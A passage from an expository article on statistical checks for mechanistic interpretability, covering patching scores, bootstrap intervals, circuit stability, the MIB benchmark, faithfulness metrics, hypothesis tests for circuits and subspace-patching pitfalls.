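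In both groups, researchers who made such tests found that an edit that works for one input often fails for another. Yan's direction for changing a tens digit failed when the hundreds digit was different, but largely worked again after Yan applied a rotation estimated for the new context. In the forecasting models, edits predicted separately for each input produced a median of 0.58 of the desired response, while a single average direction produced 0.23. Gupta and colleagues looked for a direction in TabPFN that would distinguish tables with the product *ab* from tables without it. The differences were large for individual rows, but averaging them produced a direction about 300 times shorter, and adding it to new rows had practically no effect. An operator who finds an edit that corrects one demand forecast would therefore need to test it again before using it on another.

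## How can a score be checked, and how uncertain is it?

A patching score for one pair of inputs has no sampling error. Anyone who repeats the runs on the same network gets the same number, apart from rounding. But most published scores are averages over many pairs, and different pairs would give a different average.

### The error in an average

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small does less damage to name completion than noising only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The 95% confidence intervals over 1,000 pairs, 3.68 ± 0.15 and 4.75 ± 0.14, are far apart, so sampling error doesn't explain this odd result. But the first interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 between prompts, and on 140 of the 1,000 pairs, noising every head did at least as much damage as noising the circuit.

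Such an interval is commonly calculated with the *bootstrap*. Suppose the effects on five pairs are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13, with an average of 5. A program draws five of these effects at random, allowing repeats. It might draw 2, 3, 4, 13 and 13, which average 7, or 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 2.8. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages gives an approximate interval. Five pairs are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the procedure is the same for 500. To compare two components, the program uses the same resampled pairs for both and records the difference between their averages. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of paired bootstrap to compare whole circuits.

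The bootstrap treats the resampled items as independent, but prompts built from the same template are not. For example, Vig and colleagues' prompts about professions all came from 17 sentence templates. Resampling single prompts would give an interval that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of templates, since 17 others might have given a different result. Resampling whole templates would include that uncertainty and give a wider interval.

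### Thousands of scores at once

If a component has no effect, a test at the 5% level still has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. Testing all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B would produce about 717 false alarms if none had an effect. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each neuron would need a p-value below about 0.0000035.

In a neural network, however, few effects are exactly zero, so with enough pairs almost any component passes a test against zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured 36 interactions between heads that detect the repeated name and heads that act on this information. All 36 intervals excluded zero, though chance alone would explain only one or two. But the interactions ranged from −0.503 to −0.004, and the smallest is too small to matter in practice. For a house-price model, a more useful test would be whether an effect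 exceeds, say, €1,000.

Picking the largest estimated effects also tends to overstate them. If 1,000 neurons have no average effect on a predicted price, and each estimate has a standard error of €100, the largest estimate will typically be around €320. On new pairs, the same neuron's average would be close to zero. Real effects are also overestimated when chance helped put them at the top of the list. The Bonferroni correction may remove the false alarms, but it doesn't shrink the inflated estimates. Using some pairs to select components and other pairs to measure their effects avoids this bias.

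### Does the same method find the same components twice?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how results vary with the data and the settings. When they computed the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when they estimated the effects with attribution patching.

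If an effect's standard deviation across inputs is half its mean, its average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The average can therefore be fairly precise, although some researchers regard even the exact effects as unstable. Variation between inputs matters more when a researcher uses a cutoff to turn the averages into a list of connections, because a small change in an average can move a connection across the cutoff.

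To measure this, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and used attribution patching with integrated gradients to find a circuit for each sample. They did this for three models and three tasks, including the task with years. The *Jaccard index* measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

| What changed | Average overlap | Inputs on which the circuit and model disagree |
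|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

With an overlap of 0.561, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. New datasets gave more stable circuits than bootstrap samples, which is strange because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections, but the datasets may also have differed in size. The low error in the paraphrase row isn't comparable with the errors in the other rows, because that row leaves out subject–verb agreement, a task on which one model's circuits disagreed with the model about three quarters of the time.

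Changing the settings had a larger effect. For name completion in a Llama model with one billion parameters, two variants of the method produced circuits of six and nine connections, with one in common. Both disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so neither reproduced its behaviour well. On the years task, changing the replacement value and the way of averaging scores gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with three in common, which disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of inputs. Two very different circuits can evidently reproduce a behaviour about equally well, so a small overlap doesn't prove that either is wrong.

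Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their circuits all came from gradient methods, so these thresholds may not apply to circuits chosen by exact patching.

### Networks with known answers

A stable score can still be wrong, and checking it against the truth requires a network whose mechanism is already known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so anyone can look up which components carry out each step. InterpBench makes such networks more realistic by training new transformers that keep the program's computation and circuit but have weights more like those of an ordinary model. This training doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 programs and kept the eight networks that passed a check. According to the paper,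 there is no known established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) and trained one InterpBench-style network to complete names. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it. Guessing should give about 0.5, and their random rankings gave 0.44. Attribution patching scored 0.73, and a version with integrated gradients scored 0.81. Exact patching, which both methods are meant to approximate, scored 0.28.

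They suggest that exact patching scored poorly because its long running time forced them to use fewer examples, and because separate effects may not predict joint ones. But using too few examples should pull the score towards 0.5, and the score was 0.28, which means the ranking was partly reversed, possibly because connections with negative effects were placed at the bottom. Until someone finds the reason, this result is poor evidence against exact patching. Success on known circuits may also not carry over to ordinary models, since most compiled networks lack the interactions that make ordinary models difficult to analyse.

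### The benchmark's arithmetic task

Most of the benchmark uses ordinary language models with no known circuit. A method ranks the connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, while replacing the rest with activations from a contrast input. It then calculates *faithfulness*:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing kept)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing kept)).

Here *m* is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the contrast answer. If *m* is 5 for the full model and −3 with nothing kept, a circuit with *m* = 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75, and one with *m* = 13 has a faithfulness of 2. The benchmark summarises the results for all sizes in two ways. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve of *f*, and higher is better. The *circuit–model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A faithfulness of 2 therefore improves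 the first score but worsens the second.

The arithmetic task has about 75,000 questions such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", with numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits only in Llama-3.1-8B, because GPT-2 small can't do the task and the other two models split numbers into digits. Llama-3.1-8B gets 96% of the additions and 88% of the subtractions right. Attribution patching had a distance of 0.01, compared with 0.75 for random rankings, and integrated gradients lowered it to 0.00.

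A low distance doesn't show that the problem is solved, because each range of circuit sizes counts in proportion to its width, so half the score comes from circuits with more than half the connections. A method could fail completely with every circuit smaller than 1% of the network, match the model perfectly at all larger sizes, and still have a distance below 0.01. The readout also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

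A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, the carried 1 in addition. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best method in Llama produced the expected answer in 65% of cases, compared with 45% for copying the entire vector. The methods may have missed the carry, or the model may not compute one. The second explanation would fit the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found.

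### Which method is best now?

Which method does best depends on the measure. In the 2025 shared task, a method that discarded connections whose effects changed sign between bootstrap samples did especially well on distance, while an average of four other methods had the best performance ratios. Arad and colleagues saw "no clear winner". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, the method with modified gradients, had the lowest distance for Llama-3.1 on three of five tasks and the second lowest on the other two.

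Matryoshka Attribution leads the official leaderboard, which uses the performance ratio. Its developers, Arora and colleagues, point out that even a random ranking gets about 0.25 on this measure, because every circuit becomes faithful once it includes the whole network. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that most of the method's lead comes from overshooting the original model. When ranking whole components across 12 combinations of model and task, its average distance from the original model was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. Random rankings of connections, rather than components, have distances of 0.68 to 0.75 on the benchmark's private test data.

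JuntaLearner learns which groups of heads to noise together, starting with large groups and moving to smaller ones. Its developers also measured what happens when they remove a circuit, and how much this damages the model's other abilities. The next table gives averages over three models and five tasks, including two-digit addition. Higher scores are better, no circuit gets credit above 1, and small circuits count more than in the benchmark.

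| Method | Keeping only the circuit | Removing the circuit | Removal minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Exact noising, the simplest method here, scores almost as well as the best one, but it takes a lot of computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 97 minutes on the slowest task, while JuntaLearner took 14 to 16. JuntaLearner's removal score rises to 0.67 with settings tuned for each task. However, the researchers chose the settings that scored highest on the same measure, which again introduces selection bias, this time among settings instead of neurons.

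A good benchmark result is evidence that a method finds components that can together produce a behaviour. It doesn't establish that the size of any one component's score is right, because most of these tests use only the ranking of the scores.

### Sufficient, complete and minimal

A researcher can apply similar tests to a single circuit. In the toy network, either *h*₁ or *h*₂ is enough to produce an output of 10, so a circuit with only *h*₁ is faithful because it still gives 10. To test *completeness*, the researcher removes the same parts from the circuit and the full network and checks that their outputs still agree. This circuit fails because, without *h*₁, it gives 0 and the network gives 10. (Completeness here doesn't mean that scores sum to the total.) Adding *h*₂ makes the circuit complete, but it may then fail a test of *minimality*, in which the researcher removes parts one at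 a time to find any that make no difference.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three such requirements into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is out of action, the score of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
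- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit. A Bonferroni correction allows for the number of connections tested.

Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The published circuits for completing names and for continuing years failed all three. Shi and colleagues still found the discovered circuits far better than random parts of the model.

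Passing one of these tests means only that the test did not detect a problem, which is more likely with few inputs. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the inputs and 5 below on the rest passes. For a predicted price, the distribution of errors in euros would be more informative.

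Faithfulness scores are also imperfect because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size found by four discovery methods. On 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the task with years, any year after the starting year. In 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit gave fewer such answers.

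Some disagreement is harmless because a tiny change in probability can flip a close answer, and some could be due to chance with only 100 prompts. The choice of replacement value matters more. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues altered the published circuit for continuing years. When they replaced activations with those from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of comparisons, with an average loss of 1.2 percentage points in the share of valid years. When they used zeros instead, this happened in 53.4% of comparisons, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

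### A pathway that is normally inactive

A patch can also pass a test by changing the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raise this objection to patching a direction or other subspace of an activation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, a component might have three activations, *p* = *x*, *q* = 0 and *r* = *x*, where *x* is the input and the output is 2*q* + *r*. The output doesn't depend on *p*, and *q* is constant, so *x* affects the output only through *r*. The output is 10 when *x* = 10 and 4 when *x* = 4.

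Now suppose a researcher thinks the network stores *x* in the sum *p* + *q*, which does always equal *x*. To patch this direction in the run with *x* = 4, a program raises *p* and *q* equally until their sum is 10. The activations become *p* = 7, *q* = 3 and *r* = 4, and the output is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. The patch restores the entire effect by combining *p*, which nothing uses, with *q*, which is normally inactive. Noising is also misleading, because it lowers the output from 10 to 4.

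A common defence of patching is that it gives a component only values the component really takes. Mueller and colleagues trace this defence to several earlier studies. It answers the objection when the patch replaces the whole component. Copying *p*, *q* and *r* together leaves *q* at 0, and the output changes through *r*, as it should. The defence fails for the direction *p* + *q*, because the patch sets *q* to 3. Methods that train a direction to produce the desired output are especially vulnerable, because training could find a direction like this one.

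Makelov and colleagues conclude that a successful subspace patch needs additional evidence, not that patching subspaces is useless. In the example, holding *q* at its usual value of 0 removes the effect. Patching *r* as well gives 16, well above the clean output of 10. Liu and Chen's test applies the first check to language models by forcing later neurons back into their natural ranges.

### What should come with a reported score?

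A reader should be able to find at least the following:

- **The input pairs**: how many there are, how the researchers made them, and what differs within each pair.
- **The replacement value**: an activation from the contrast input, an average, zero or something else.
- **The direction of patching**: noising or denoising, or preferably both.
- **The readout and its units**: euros, logits or a percentage, and a percentage of what.
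- **An interval**: one that allows for shared templates, calculated on pairs that played no part in selecting the component.
- **A held-out intervention**: a new patch whose result the score predicted before anyone ran it.

If the score is a gradient estimate, it should also come with exact patches of the main components, or at least a reliability score such as Zhang and Wang's. The held-out intervention is the item most often missing. Kadu and colleagues came close to including one when they fixed in advance how small the interaction had to be and then repeated their four-run test on new prompts.

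A satisfactory report for a model of electricity demand could be short. Replacing one head's output with its value from the previous day lowers the forecast peak by 40 megawatts on average, with an interval of 34 to 46, over 500 pairs of days that the researchers hadn't used to choose the head. They predict that the same replacement will lower the forecast peak by about 40 megawatts on 200 days from the following winter, and the actual reduction is 37 megawatts.
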